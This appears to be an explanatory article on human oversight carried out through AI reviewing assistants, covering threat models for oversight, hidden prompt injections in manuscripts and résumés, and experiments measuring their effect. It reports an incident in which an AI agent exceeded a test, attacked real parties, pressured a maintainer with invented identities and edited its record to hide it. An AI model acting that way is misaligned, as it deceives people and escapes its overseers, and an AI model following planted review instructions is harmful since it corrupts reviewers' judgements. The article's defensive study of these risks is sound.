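# Human oversight through an AI assistant that attackers can manipulate

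## How people supervise material through an AI assistant

A reviewing assistant is an AI system that reads material on a person's behalf and summarises it, ranks it, flags parts of it or recommends what to do with it. Journal editors can use one on manuscripts, software maintainers on code, recruiters on job applications and moderators on messages. Engineers also use reviewing assistants to monitor AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human help and can produce more log entries than anyone could read. In each case a person, the reviewer, remains responsible for the decision but sees the material wholly or partly through the assistant. Anyone who can influence the assistant can therefore influence what the reviewer notices and approves.

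### From the material to the decision

The maintainer of a software library may use an AI assistant to review a change proposed by an outside programmer. The material under review is the changed code and the programmer's note. The assistant reads both and produces some output, perhaps a paragraph with a warning. A display shows the maintainer this output, with the original code visible, collapsed or absent. The maintainer forms a judgement about the change, then decides to accept it, refuse it or ask a colleague.

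Each link works with what the previous one passed on. If the assistant overlooks a line that sends passwords to an outside server, the screen won't show that line, however carefully it is laid out. The maintainer will catch the omission only by opening the file or by happening to know something that contradicts the summary.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe monitoring as a signal detection task in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong until there are enough to justify stepping in. The cues have to be available, and the person has to notice them and interpret them correctly. When a person reviews material through an assistant, whether cues are available depends largely on the assistant and the display. Training can help the reviewer notice and interpret the cues that appear on the screen, but it can't help with cues that are missing from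 it.

### Filtering, summarising and recommending

An assistant that filters determines which items the reviewer sees. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists such preselection as a possible aid to oversight. In hiring, for example, a tool could set aside the applicants whose AI evaluation was obviously fair, leaving the person considerably fewer cases to check. But filtering removes whole items, usually without leaving any sign that would prompt the reviewer to ask about them. Reviewers who see only flagged code changes also lose their sense of what unflagged ones look like, so they have little basis for judging the filter. Ranking has a similar but milder effect, since low-ranked items stay on the list but few people scroll far enough to see them.

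A summary includes every item but shortens each one. It loses the exact wording, the qualifications, and the small oddities that help an experienced reader notice a problem. For example, "Updates the login module" may accurately describe a change that also contains one disastrous line. The reviewer knows the change exists and can open it, but if the summary omits the problem, they have no reason to look.

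A recommendation such as "approve" can hide the reasons for it and the degree of doubt behind it, even when the full material is on the screen. It also reaches reviewers before they have formed their own opinion. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. A high score makes the judge more likely to find a high risk, because it works as an anchor and draws attention to whatever agrees with it. The judge still has the whole case file but has lost the chance to form an independent first impression of it.

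A single product may well filter, summarise and recommend at once. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished between automating the gathering of information, its analysis, the choice of an action and the carrying out of that action. Filtering falls mostly under gathering, summarising under analysis and recommending under choice. They also argued that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. Here, a reviewer who used to read documents now judges statements about them, which is a different skill.

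### Supervisory control and the ironies of automation

Long before language models, Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began studying this kind of work in the 1960s under the name supervisory control. In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system and oversees its work. The name comes from an analogy with a supervisor of human staff, who gives general directions and receives summaries of the details. Sheridan described a cycle in which the supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns something for the next plan.

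In the strict sense of the term, the computer acts on the world by itself and corrects its actions using sensor readings, as an autopilot does. In a looser sense, the computer need only condense data for display or turn a person's commands into detailed actions. Most reviewing assistants fit the looser sense. In both cases, the supervisor sees the process through the computer and may be unable to tell from the screen how a result came about.

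Monitoring is the weak step in this cycle, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks. She observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate what they can and leave operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Much of the remaining work is watching for rare faults. Drawing on vigilance experiments, she held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, and she asked who would notice when the alarm system itself was not working. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

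Her more serious objection is that a company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. If the computer takes in more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot follow its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Operators also lose knowledge they don't use. She reported a concern that the operators of her day, who had once run their plants by hand, brought skills to the monitoring job that later generations would not have.

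Some of this applies less strongly to a person reading papers or code. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a manuscript can usually wait, and a reviewer who doubts the assistant can stop and read the original. That is feasible for one document, but with many documents, a reviewer who reads every original saves no time. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which operators performed worse with computer aid because they made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer. Her advice that automatic systems should make their failures obvious is also hard to follow here, because a wrong summary can be as fluent as a right one.

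The reviewer is also in a worse position than the plant operator because papers, applications and code, unlike coolant temperatures, are written by people, some of whom badly want a particular decision and may try to mislead the reviewer. In an indirect prompt injection, someone places text in material an AI system will read, written so that the system treats it as an instruction. This can work because a language model takes in the reviewer's request and the submitted document together, and has no fully reliable way to separate what it should follow from what it should only read. The reviewer may then receive a report that serves the author's purpose and looks like any other.

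### When oversight is effective

Human oversight requires more than a person at the end of the chain. In the summer of 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to work out what AI oversight consists of. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues name a general framework as the meeting's main outcome in *Challenges of Human Oversight*. The version that Gaube and colleagues published defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity intended to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

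The framework separates a task from the oversight of that task, and an AI assistant that reviews material can be part of either. When a recruiter uses one to sort applications, the assistant is part of the task, and the recruiter has to oversee it as well as choose candidates. When an engineer uses one to watch AI agents, the assistant is part of the oversight, so the engineer supervises the agents through another AI system. Gaube and colleagues offer organisations a template for recording, among other things, the conditions under which such oversight tools fail, and they warn that attackers can target the oversight arrangement itself. They filled in the template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this exposed a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two designated overseers. This is decent evidence that the template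 helps find gaps on paper, but the exercise did not measure whether it reduced harm.

Sterz and colleagues ask what must be true of the overseer, and arrive at four conditions by conceptual analysis.

- Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including which risk is at hand and which action would avert it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Causal power means being able to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that malfunctions gives none, and neither does a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections by default.
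- Self-control means being able to decide on a course of action and follow through with it. Severe lack of sleep removes it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests involved. A personnel manager whose duty is to invite only the best candidates may be reluctant to correct an unfair ranking if that means inviting people who look weaker on paper.

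An overseer is effective only if all four conditions hold to a degree that suits the context. Interference with a reviewing assistant undermines epistemic access, but the other conditions can still appear to be met, since the controls work and the reviewer is alert and well-intentioned. If the assistant filters what the reviewer sees, interference also undermines causal power, at least in practice, because reviewers don't reject code changes they have never seen.

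Sterz and colleagues hold that epistemic access, causal power and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. On this view, if a manipulated summary deceives a reviewer about the decisive fact, the reviewer is not fully responsible for the approval, even though their name is on it. The case is different for a reviewer who had good reason to distrust the summary and never opened the file. Gaube and colleagues note that overseers can become scapegoats for the failures of designers or organisations.

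Some experimental evidence supports the link between choice, knowledge and responsibility. In a study built around a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw themselves as less of a cause of the crash than participants who had one. These findings are self-reports, and a reviewer deceived by an assistant may feel very well informed.

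European law requires parts of this. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces with the amendments of July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice and discount evidence against it, particularly where the system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions, as a reviewing assistant does. None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring,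 and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### A queue of 1,000 items

Suppose that 1,000 code changes are waiting for review and 10 of them are harmful. The prevalence, the share of items that contain a real problem, is 1%. The assistant flags 9 of the 10 harmful changes, so its catch rate, the share of real problems that it detects, is 90%. It also flags 99 of the 990 harmless changes, so its false alarm rate, the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, is 10%. The maintainer now has 108 flagged changes to look at, and 9 of them are harmful. Even with a fairly good assistant, eleven flags in twelve are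 false because harmful changes are so rare.

The catch rate of the whole review depends on the maintainer as well. Write $a$ for the assistant's catch rate, $r_f$ for the share of flagged harmful items that the maintainer recognises as harmful, and $r_u$ for the share of unflagged harmful items that the maintainer finds anyway. Then

$$\text{overall catch rate} = a\,r_f + (1-a)\,r_u.$$

If the maintainer recognises 8 of the 9 harmful changes that the assistant flagged and opens no unflagged changes, $r_u$ is zero and the review catches 8 of the 10 harmful changes, or 80%. While $r_u$ is zero, the review cannot catch more harmful changes than the assistant flags, however careful the maintainer is. To raise $r_u$, the maintainer has to open some of the 892 changes that the assistant passed as harmless, only one of which is harmful.

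If someone influences the assistant so that it no longer flags 5 of the 9 harmful changes it would have caught, its catch rate drops from 90% to 40%. The maintainer's list shrinks only from 108 changes to 103, a difference that ordinary weekly variation could easily explain. The share of all 1,000 changes that the assistant classifies correctly falls from 90% to 89.5%. An assistant that flagged nothing would score 99% on that measure. Only a count of the harmful changes that got through would reveal the damage, and in an ordinary queue nobody knows beforehand which ten changes are harmful.

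## Where an attacker can interfere with the review

Security engineers look for a system's weak points by threat modelling. They draw the system, mark where information passes between parts with different rights, list what needs protecting, and work through the ways an attacker could do damage. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to human oversight. Five of the seven authors work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the national cybersecurity agency. The other two, Kevin Baum and Markus Langer, are academics who also helped write the account of the four conditions of effective oversight. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues start by observing that overseers are worth attacking because organisations rely on them as a safeguard. Each login, screen and message that oversight requires adds to the attack surface, the set of points where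 an attacker could influence a system.

### The oversight system as a diagram

Their diagram has six parts. Three are outside the oversight system: the users of the AI system, the overseers' superiors, and an external advisory board. The other three are the AI system, the oversight personnel, and what the authors call the human oversight IT system, which is all the software the personnel need for their work.

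Users send inputs to the AI system and receive its outputs. They can also report problems directly to the overseers, and Ditz and colleagues consider such reports an important signal in many applications. The AI system sends data about its operation to the overseers, who send back interventions, such as a correction or a command to shut down. The overseers also feed this data into their own IT system, which returns decision support. They report to their superiors and receive instructions from them, and the advisory board gives them guidelines. Almost everyone in the diagram can therefore communicate directly with the overseers, and each of these channels could carry misleading information.

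A trust boundary is a point where information passes between parts of a system that have different rights or deserve different trust. Ditz and colleagues count intervention as one of these rights, so an overseer who can stop the AI system ranks above it. They find five boundaries, one of which is between the users and the AI system. The other four separate the overseers from the users, the AI system, the superiors and the advisory board. They list none between the overseers and their own IT system.

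Security engineers call the things that need protection assets. Two are physical: the overseers' login credentials and any personal data about users that the overseers need. A doctor, for example, can't judge a suggested diagnosis without the patient's records. Another seven assets are abstract. Three of them are the usual goals of information security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. The other four are the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer: epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions.

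Treating the four conditions as assets makes the model useful for reviewing, because an attack that misleads, exhausts or bribes the overseer then counts as a breach even if it leaves every file intact. A conventional security audit could still pass the system, since its files would be secret, correct and available.

### Six kinds of threat

Ditz and colleagues looked for threats using STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg published at Microsoft in 1999. The name combines the initials of its six threat categories. Several of the examples below come from Ditz and colleagues' test case, an eye clinic where an AI system reads retinal scans and suggests diagnoses while doctors oversee it.

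| Category | What the attacker does | Example in oversight | Main assets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Acts under someone else's identity | An outsider with a doctor's login works in the oversight system as that doctor | Credentials, confidentiality, self-control |
| Tampering | Changes data or the system's behaviour | A patient alters what the scanner records, and the AI system misreads the eye | Integrity, epistemic access |
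| Repudiation | Does something forbidden that nobody can trace afterwards | A bribed overseer carries out a prohibited operation and changes the log | Integrity, fitting intentions |
| Information disclosure | Reads data without permission | An outsider reads patient data passing between a doctor and the oversight software | Confidentiality, user data |
| Denial of service | Makes part of the system unavailable | The clinic's network goes down; the scanner still works, but doctors can't oversee it effectively | Availability, epistemic access |
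| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights beyond those granted | The AI system acquires rights similar to the overseers' and overrides their interventions | Causal power |

Spoofing is not a convincing example of a threat to self-control. Ditz and colleagues argue that it is one because the system attributes the intruder's actions to the overseer. But a doctor whose login someone has stolen can still decide and act as before, which is what Sterz and colleagues meant by self-control. Coercion is a better example, since a threatened overseer loses control of their own actions.

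The clinic also has a weakness that doesn't depend on an attacker. Its doctors oversee the AI system they use, so a doctor who reports one of its errors may have to admit relying on that error. A recruiter who oversees the assistant that ranks their applicants can face the same conflict.

The model covers places and kinds of attack, but does not include estimates of how easy each attack would be or how much harm it would do. The authors recommend that organisations estimate both for their own systems.

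### An assistant inside the oversight system

A reviewing assistant that supports human oversight is part of the oversight IT system, because it provides decision support. Ditz and colleagues mention such assistants only briefly, as a future development. They say that AI that simplifies complex matters for overseers may itself become a target.

In the published diagram, operating data reaches the overseers first, and they pass it to their software. As the paper notes, the data could instead go directly to the software without adding a boundary crossing. But when that software is a reviewing assistant, it handles the outsider's text before any person has seen it and turns it into a report that the reviewer takes to come from their own side. The diagram has no boundary between the reviewer and the assistant, so someone working from it would have no particular reason to check that report. A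 threat model for a reviewing assistant should therefore add a sixth boundary there.

People are poor at noticing attacks through an AI assistant when they don't expect them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate, to complete with an AI agent that the researchers had compromised. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about security. Only 8.6% perceived an attack and 2.7% identified it correctly, although 75.3% felt confident that they could perceive AI risks. In some scenarios, experts in the field were more susceptible than other people. The participants' job was to finish a task, so a person with an explicit duty to check the agent might do better.

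Li and colleagues sort their nine scenarios by what the user assumes about the agent. In five, the user assumes that it works from authentic information; in three, that its memory is accurate; and in one, that its actions are faithful. For a reviewing assistant, the first two assumptions concern the material it reviews and the context it has stored. An attacker can also interfere with the display, change the size of the queue, or target the reviewer directly.

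### From the material to the screen

The material is the easiest thing for an outsider to influence, because outsiders write it and the reviewer has asked for it. For example, they can hide text in a paper or a job application, which counts as tampering under STRIDE. Epistemic access then fails for that item, because the reviewer would see an ordinary favourable report, though they could still check it against the original document. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports the results of a 2026 public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models. The attacks had to leave no sign in the agent's final report, and they succeeded in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model. Newer models have since superseded all 13.

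Interference with the assistant's stored context or supply chain lasts longer. The stored context may include house rules, notes on earlier decisions, or a collection of documents that the assistant consults. The supply chain consists of the model, plug-ins and ready-made instructions that other people produced. A manipulated submission usually affects only the report on that submission, while a false note or an altered component can affect every later report that draws on it, including reports on honest people's work. Ditz and colleagues point out that tampering with a model before delivery can leave behaviour in it that attackers exploit only after an organisation has started using it.

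If a maintainer's assistant holds a false note that a certain contributor is trustworthy, the maintainer would see mild reports on all of that contributor's changes. Asking the assistant again would probably produce the same answer, and the maintainer could easily mistake this consistency for reliability. A maintainer who opens one file and finds a problem may correct that report, assume the mistake was random and leave the note in place. The maintainer therefore loses epistemic access to many changes at once. If the assistant also decides which changes reach the maintainer, the maintainer loses some causal power too.

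The display can mislead even when the assistant has done its work correctly. In the eye clinic, the oversight software chooses which slice of a scan to show and which region to enlarge, and it colours areas by severity. If someone interfered with those choices, the doctor could be looking at the wrong part of the scan even though the AI system's diagnosis and the stored images were still correct. Similarly, if the assistant's warnings never reached a code reviewer, the reviewer would see an empty warning panel, which normally means that the assistant found nothing. Explanations on the screen can also mislead. In each case the reviewer loses epistemic access, the ability to see and understand what they need to judge the AI system's output.

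The display also carries the reviewer's commands back to the system. A reviewer may press "reject" and see a confirmation while the change goes through anyway. They know what is wrong and have tried to stop it, so the condition that fails is causal power. Since the screen would look the same as after a successful rejection, only a check of the software itself would show that the rejection had failed.

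### The queue and the reviewer

An attacker can interfere with the review by making the queue longer, without influencing the assistant. In the earlier example of 1,000 code changes, the maintainer had 108 flagged changes to examine, 9 of which were harmful. With nine hours available, the maintainer can spend five minutes on each. If the attacker submits another 1,000 harmless changes and the assistant wrongly flags 10% of them, as before, the list grows to 208. The maintainer then has just over two and a half minutes per change, and the harmful share of the list falls from one in 12 to one in 23.

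The assistant's catch rate and false alarm rate haven't changed, so testing the assistant would reveal no problem. To the maintainer, the flood would look like a busy week. With less time for each change, the maintainer has less epistemic access, and self-control may fail as they tire. The effect is a denial of service, though Ditz and colleagues apply that category to networks and software, not to an overseer's time. AI could make such flooding easier. Piergiorgio Ladisa, who researches software supply chain security, told Reuters (2026) that autonomous agents could dramatically increase the scale of attempts to get malicious code accepted.

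Attackers can also approach the reviewer directly. They may pose as a manager, an adviser or a satisfied user, so that their message looks like an ordinary instruction or a helpful comment. Such deception undermines the reviewer's epistemic access, while threats undermine self-control and bribes undermine fitting intentions. A threatened or bribed reviewer knows what is happening, but colleagues who check the record later would see an approval from an authorised person.

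Attackers can sometimes use the assistant itself to persuade the reviewer. OWASP, an organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes this in its list of ten risks for AI agents as ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes it as confident, polished explanations that mislead human operators into approving harmful actions. The summary in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) is broader and includes using people's excessive trust to extract sensitive data from them.

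OWASP classifies the manipulation of an agent's goals (ASI01), supply chain (ASI04) and memory (ASI06) separately from ASI09. This separation is helpful because a reviewer can trust a bad report too much whatever caused it, and fixing one cause doesn't change that trust. However, Sotiropoulos and colleagues offer little evidence for ASI09. They say that their list responds to real incidents and name an example for six of the ten risks, but not for ASI09.

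### An agent presses a maintainer to accept harmful code

A well-documented case of pressure on a reviewer came in July 2026 from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government laboratory that tests what advanced AI models can do, including whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. They had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

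In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 proposed a harmful change to a public open-source project, then used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to contribute to, noticed the harmful code and posted a warning. According to Reuters, which reconstructed the exchange from archived messages and emails, the account behind the change replied that the code was harmless, and a second account, supposedly belonging to an engineer in Germany, agreed. Willison (2026), a blog post quoting AISI's technical report, shows that the second account claimed to have reviewed the code itself and that the first thanked it for its "independent verification". The maintainer therefore had to weigh one stranger's warning against what looked like two separate assurances.

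The replies made Demir wonder whether he was accusing someone wrongly. He asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude about the code to confirm his suspicion, then stood by his warning. The project's creator agreed and rejected the change for security reasons. AISI's account credits a human maintainer with catching the code, but on Reuters' evidence, the warning came from Demir, an outsider with no duty to review it. Reuters could not reach the creator, so nobody outside the project knows whether the creator would have rejected the change without Demir's warning.

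In the Federal Office's diagram, Demir's warning and the false assurances both followed the line by which users report problems to overseers, so closing that line would have blocked the warning too. The invented identities were spoofing, and the proposed code was attempted tampering. When Demir publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, which comes close to repudiation.

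There is no sign that the agent compromised an assistant the maintainer was using, so the case is mainly evidence about direct pressure on a reviewer. The agent did, however, leave text meant to influence other people's AI coding tools. Claude's help to Demir shows that an AI assistant can support a reviewer under pressure, but an assistant that had acted on such text might have answered differently.

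AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a more reliable technical barrier. It is less certain how far the case applies outside the laboratory. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe, wrongly, that the exercise could not be solved within its limits, but agents sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions. Willison found the attacks on real targets entirely unsurprising given the open internet access and disabled filters, but AISI's staff, who had chosen those conditions, had not expected behaviour this severe.

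AISI's own oversight of the agents was also weak. The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and staff learned of them on the morning of the 28th, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Before the alert, they had the causal power to intervene but lacked the epistemic access, because no tool was monitoring the exercise as it ran. In October, AISI (2026) reported that it had worked extensively on security, isolation and monitoring since the incident. Anthropic notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

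Even with better monitoring, overseers still have to interpret what an agent writes about its own actions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers produced similar results, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. The researchers warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder. An assistant that summarises an agent's log might repeat the agent's claim that its targets are simulated, and an engineer who reads only the summary would then have little reason to stop a real attack.

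## Hidden instructions to AI readers in peer review and hiring

In July 2025, journalists reported that some research manuscripts contained hidden text asking AI systems for a favourable review. Staff at Indeed, a large job site, have found similar text in résumés. Both are indirect prompt injections written by the people being judged. These cases show that people have tried to influence reviewing assistants, but it is much harder to establish whether anyone got a paper accepted or a job interview that way.

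### Manuscripts on a public server

Reporters at the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 English-language preprints on the public server arXiv, according to Nikkei Asia's *Researchers hide AI prompts in papers* (2025). Preprints are manuscripts that have not yet gone through formal peer review. The lead authors belonged to 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan and KAIST in South Korea. Ten days later, the journal Nature reported its own search. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some researchers are hiding secret messages in their papers*, Nature found 18 such preprints, all related to computer science, whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries. Nikkei counted only lead authors' institutions, which probably explains most of the gap between 14 and 44. The two sets of papers may overlap, so the combined total may be less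 than 35.

Outsiders could find these texts because anyone can download the source files that authors upload to the server, which keeps old versions even after an author posts a corrected one. Nil Mamano, a computer scientist who examined some of the papers for *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) on the Blog of the APA, presumes that the authors forgot to remove the instructions before uploading. Neither count would include authors who remembered to remove them or who sent the manuscript only to a conference. Mamano also noticed that many of the instructions had identical wording, which suggests that authors were sharing them.

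One author told Mamano why they had used a hidden instruction. They believed that one review of an earlier paper of theirs had been written entirely by AI. That reviewer recommended rejection and ignored follow-up questions. The other two reviewers leaned towards acceptance, but the editors didn't bring in anyone else. The author compared the hidden instruction to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who has been stealing it, because neither hurts anyone unless someone breaks the rules.

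The stolen-lunch comparison would fit a hidden instruction that only revealed the use of AI. An instruction to praise the paper also benefits its author, and at a selective conference it harms other authors, who have done nothing wrong. When Mamano suggested an instruction with no request for favourable treatment, the author said that in hindsight they would have preferred one like that. But they doubted it would be much use, because a reviewer who noticed it could easily work around it.

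### How the conferences responded

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected the hot-sauce argument in a July 2025 statement. In its *Publication Ethics*, ICML calls a hidden request for a favourable AI review scientific misconduct, even though its 2025 rules barred reviewers from using AI to write reviews. It compares the request to an author offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even though the reviewer is not supposed to take it.

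ICML's organisers learned about hidden instructions in submissions after they had decided which papers to accept, and then found a "handful" of cases among the accepted papers. They reported the authors to the conference's oversight committee and board but let the papers stand, because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably made travel arrangements. These acceptances are not evidence that the instructions worked, because ICML did not report whether any reviewer of those papers had used AI, and the papers may have been good enough to accept anyway.

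Another conference was stricter with the author whom Mamano interviewed, and rejected the paper without sending it to reviewers (a desk rejection). Its policies had not explicitly banned hidden instructions, and the author learned only from the rejection that they counted as misconduct. The co-authors had not known about the hidden text beforehand.

By 2026, conferences had explicit rules against prompt injection. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids any attempt and allows the organisers to reject all submissions by the same author, even if not every author of the offending paper knew. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, NeurIPS (2026), also strictly prohibits attempts. The International Conference on Learning Representations, ICLR, however, treats a hidden instruction as a form of collusion if it results in a positive AI-written review. To apply this rule, organisers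 would need to show that an AI wrote the review and that the instruction swayed it, which is much harder than finding the hidden text in a file.

### Organisers use hidden text to catch reviewers

ICML's 2025 statement allowed hidden text intended to detect AI use by reviewers, and in 2026 its organisers used such text themselves, as *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes. Reviewers worked under either Policy A, which banned AI, or Policy B, which let them use it to understand papers and polish their reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A.

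For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added a hidden request that any AI include both in its review. A person who writes their own review is extremely unlikely to use both phrases. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at 0.0001, and a person checked every flagged review.

They found that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI had used it in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. They deleted those reviews and removed from the reviewer pool the 51 people who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, from 398 "reciprocal" reviewers, whom authors nominate to review in return for having their own work reviewed.

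This is the most direct evidence that hidden text in a manuscript can get past a human reviewer. In 795 cases, an AI copied the phrases from the paper into a review that a person was responsible for and submitted. The number of AI-written reviews was probably higher, since Agarwal and colleagues expect their method to catch mainly people who paste an AI's output straight into the form. However, reviewers who missed a stock phrase might still have noticed undeserved praise, which is harder to overlook. The organisers did not study how the deleted reviews would have affected decisions.

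NeurIPS used hidden text in the same way in 2026, and one reviewer initially rejected a paper because of it. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, noticed the text in the first of his eight assigned papers and assumed the authors had put it there. He reversed the rejection only after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading other researchers' discussions of it online. Auer thinks other reviewers may have penalised papers for the same reason. The NeurIPS committee told The Transmitter that it replies to reviewers who notice the text and tells them not to mark papers down.

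Auer also objects that such traps treat reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML operation, reports "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of pasted reviews. Shah is not a neutral source, but the 795 reviews suggest that a ban alone was not enough.

### What hidden instructions do to AI-written reviews

A hidden instruction in a paper changes a decision only if the reviewer gives the paper to an AI, the AI follows the instruction, the reviewer adopts the AI's output, and the altered review is enough to change the outcome. Nearly all the experiments measure whether the AI follows the instruction.

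The results range from almost no effect to complete control. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (Choi, Jun and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models from 2024 on a urology paper, 30 times in each condition. A hidden instruction in the paper raised the share of reviews recommending acceptance from 0% to nearly 100%. The models also became worse at finding flaws that the researchers had planted. They found all the planted flaws in the methods section 25.6% of the time, compared with 56.3% without the instruction. A reviewer who ignores the AI's verdict but relies on its list of problems could therefore still miss flaws.

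*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that a simple instruction raised the average AI rating of 1,441 papers by only about 0.35 points, to 7.21.

Much of this variation comes from the choice of model. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested 12 models on 898 papers from three conferences. Of the papers that Google's Gemini-3-Flash first scored below 8 out of 10, 63% to 69%, depending on the conference, reached 8 or more once they contained a hidden instruction. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the share was 0.3% to 4.9%. Both companies have since released stronger models.

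The high figures can be misleading because lenient models have fewer low scores to raise. Before manipulation, Gemini-3-Flash scored only 13.3% of the ICLR 2025 papers below 8, so lifting 62.6% of those changed the result for about 8% of all the papers. For NeurIPS 2022, where 44.3% of papers started below 8, the result changed for 29% of all the papers. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) found that many models recommended more than 95% of papers for acceptance without any manipulation. Authors have little to gain by manipulating such models, which reviewers have little reason to consult anyway.

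Evidence is mixed on whether a reviewer can protect the assistant by instructing it differently. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), a commentary, reports that hidden instructions had no effect when the AI was explicitly asked for criticism. But Choi and colleagues also tested a stricter request, with many repetitions, and the scores still rose in all three models.

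Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, tested whether an explicit warning helps models resist hidden instructions. They gave 180 medical manuscripts to four models and recorded whether each model recommended acceptance. They then hid an instruction in the manuscripts to recommend the opposite. The models changed their recommendation in 84.4% of cases without a warning, and in 76.8% when told to disregard any recommendation in the manuscript. The researchers conclude that warnings do not meaningfully help.

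Their detailed results are more encouraging. The models had accepted most manuscripts at first, so 643 of the 720 hidden instructions pushed towards rejection, which no author would want for their own paper. Of the 77 that pushed towards acceptance, 58 (75%) worked without the warning and 31 (40%) with it. These numbers are small, and each model judged each manuscript only once per condition, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency. Noticing the instruction was also not enough to stop it from working. After the warning, DeepSeek-V3 pointed out the hidden text in 61% of manuscripts but still changed its recommendation in 99%.

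Assistants may seldom mention hidden instructions unless they are warned about them. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports a test on 50 rejected papers in which one AI review system detected the manipulation in eight, usually treating it as a serious ethical violation.

None of these experiments measured how the altered reviews affected the decisions of human reviewers or editors. Some indirect evidence suggests that AI help influences people when nobody has manipulated it. Li, Xiong and colleagues cite a study in which 27% of ICLR reviewers who received optional AI feedback revised their assessments. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews*, the paper behind ICML's detection method, cites an estimate that at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews were written with AI assistance. Those reviews often gave higher scores, but this is only a correlation. A manipulated review might also be easier to spot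 than an ordinary one if its praise doesn't match the paper.

### Résumés on Indeed

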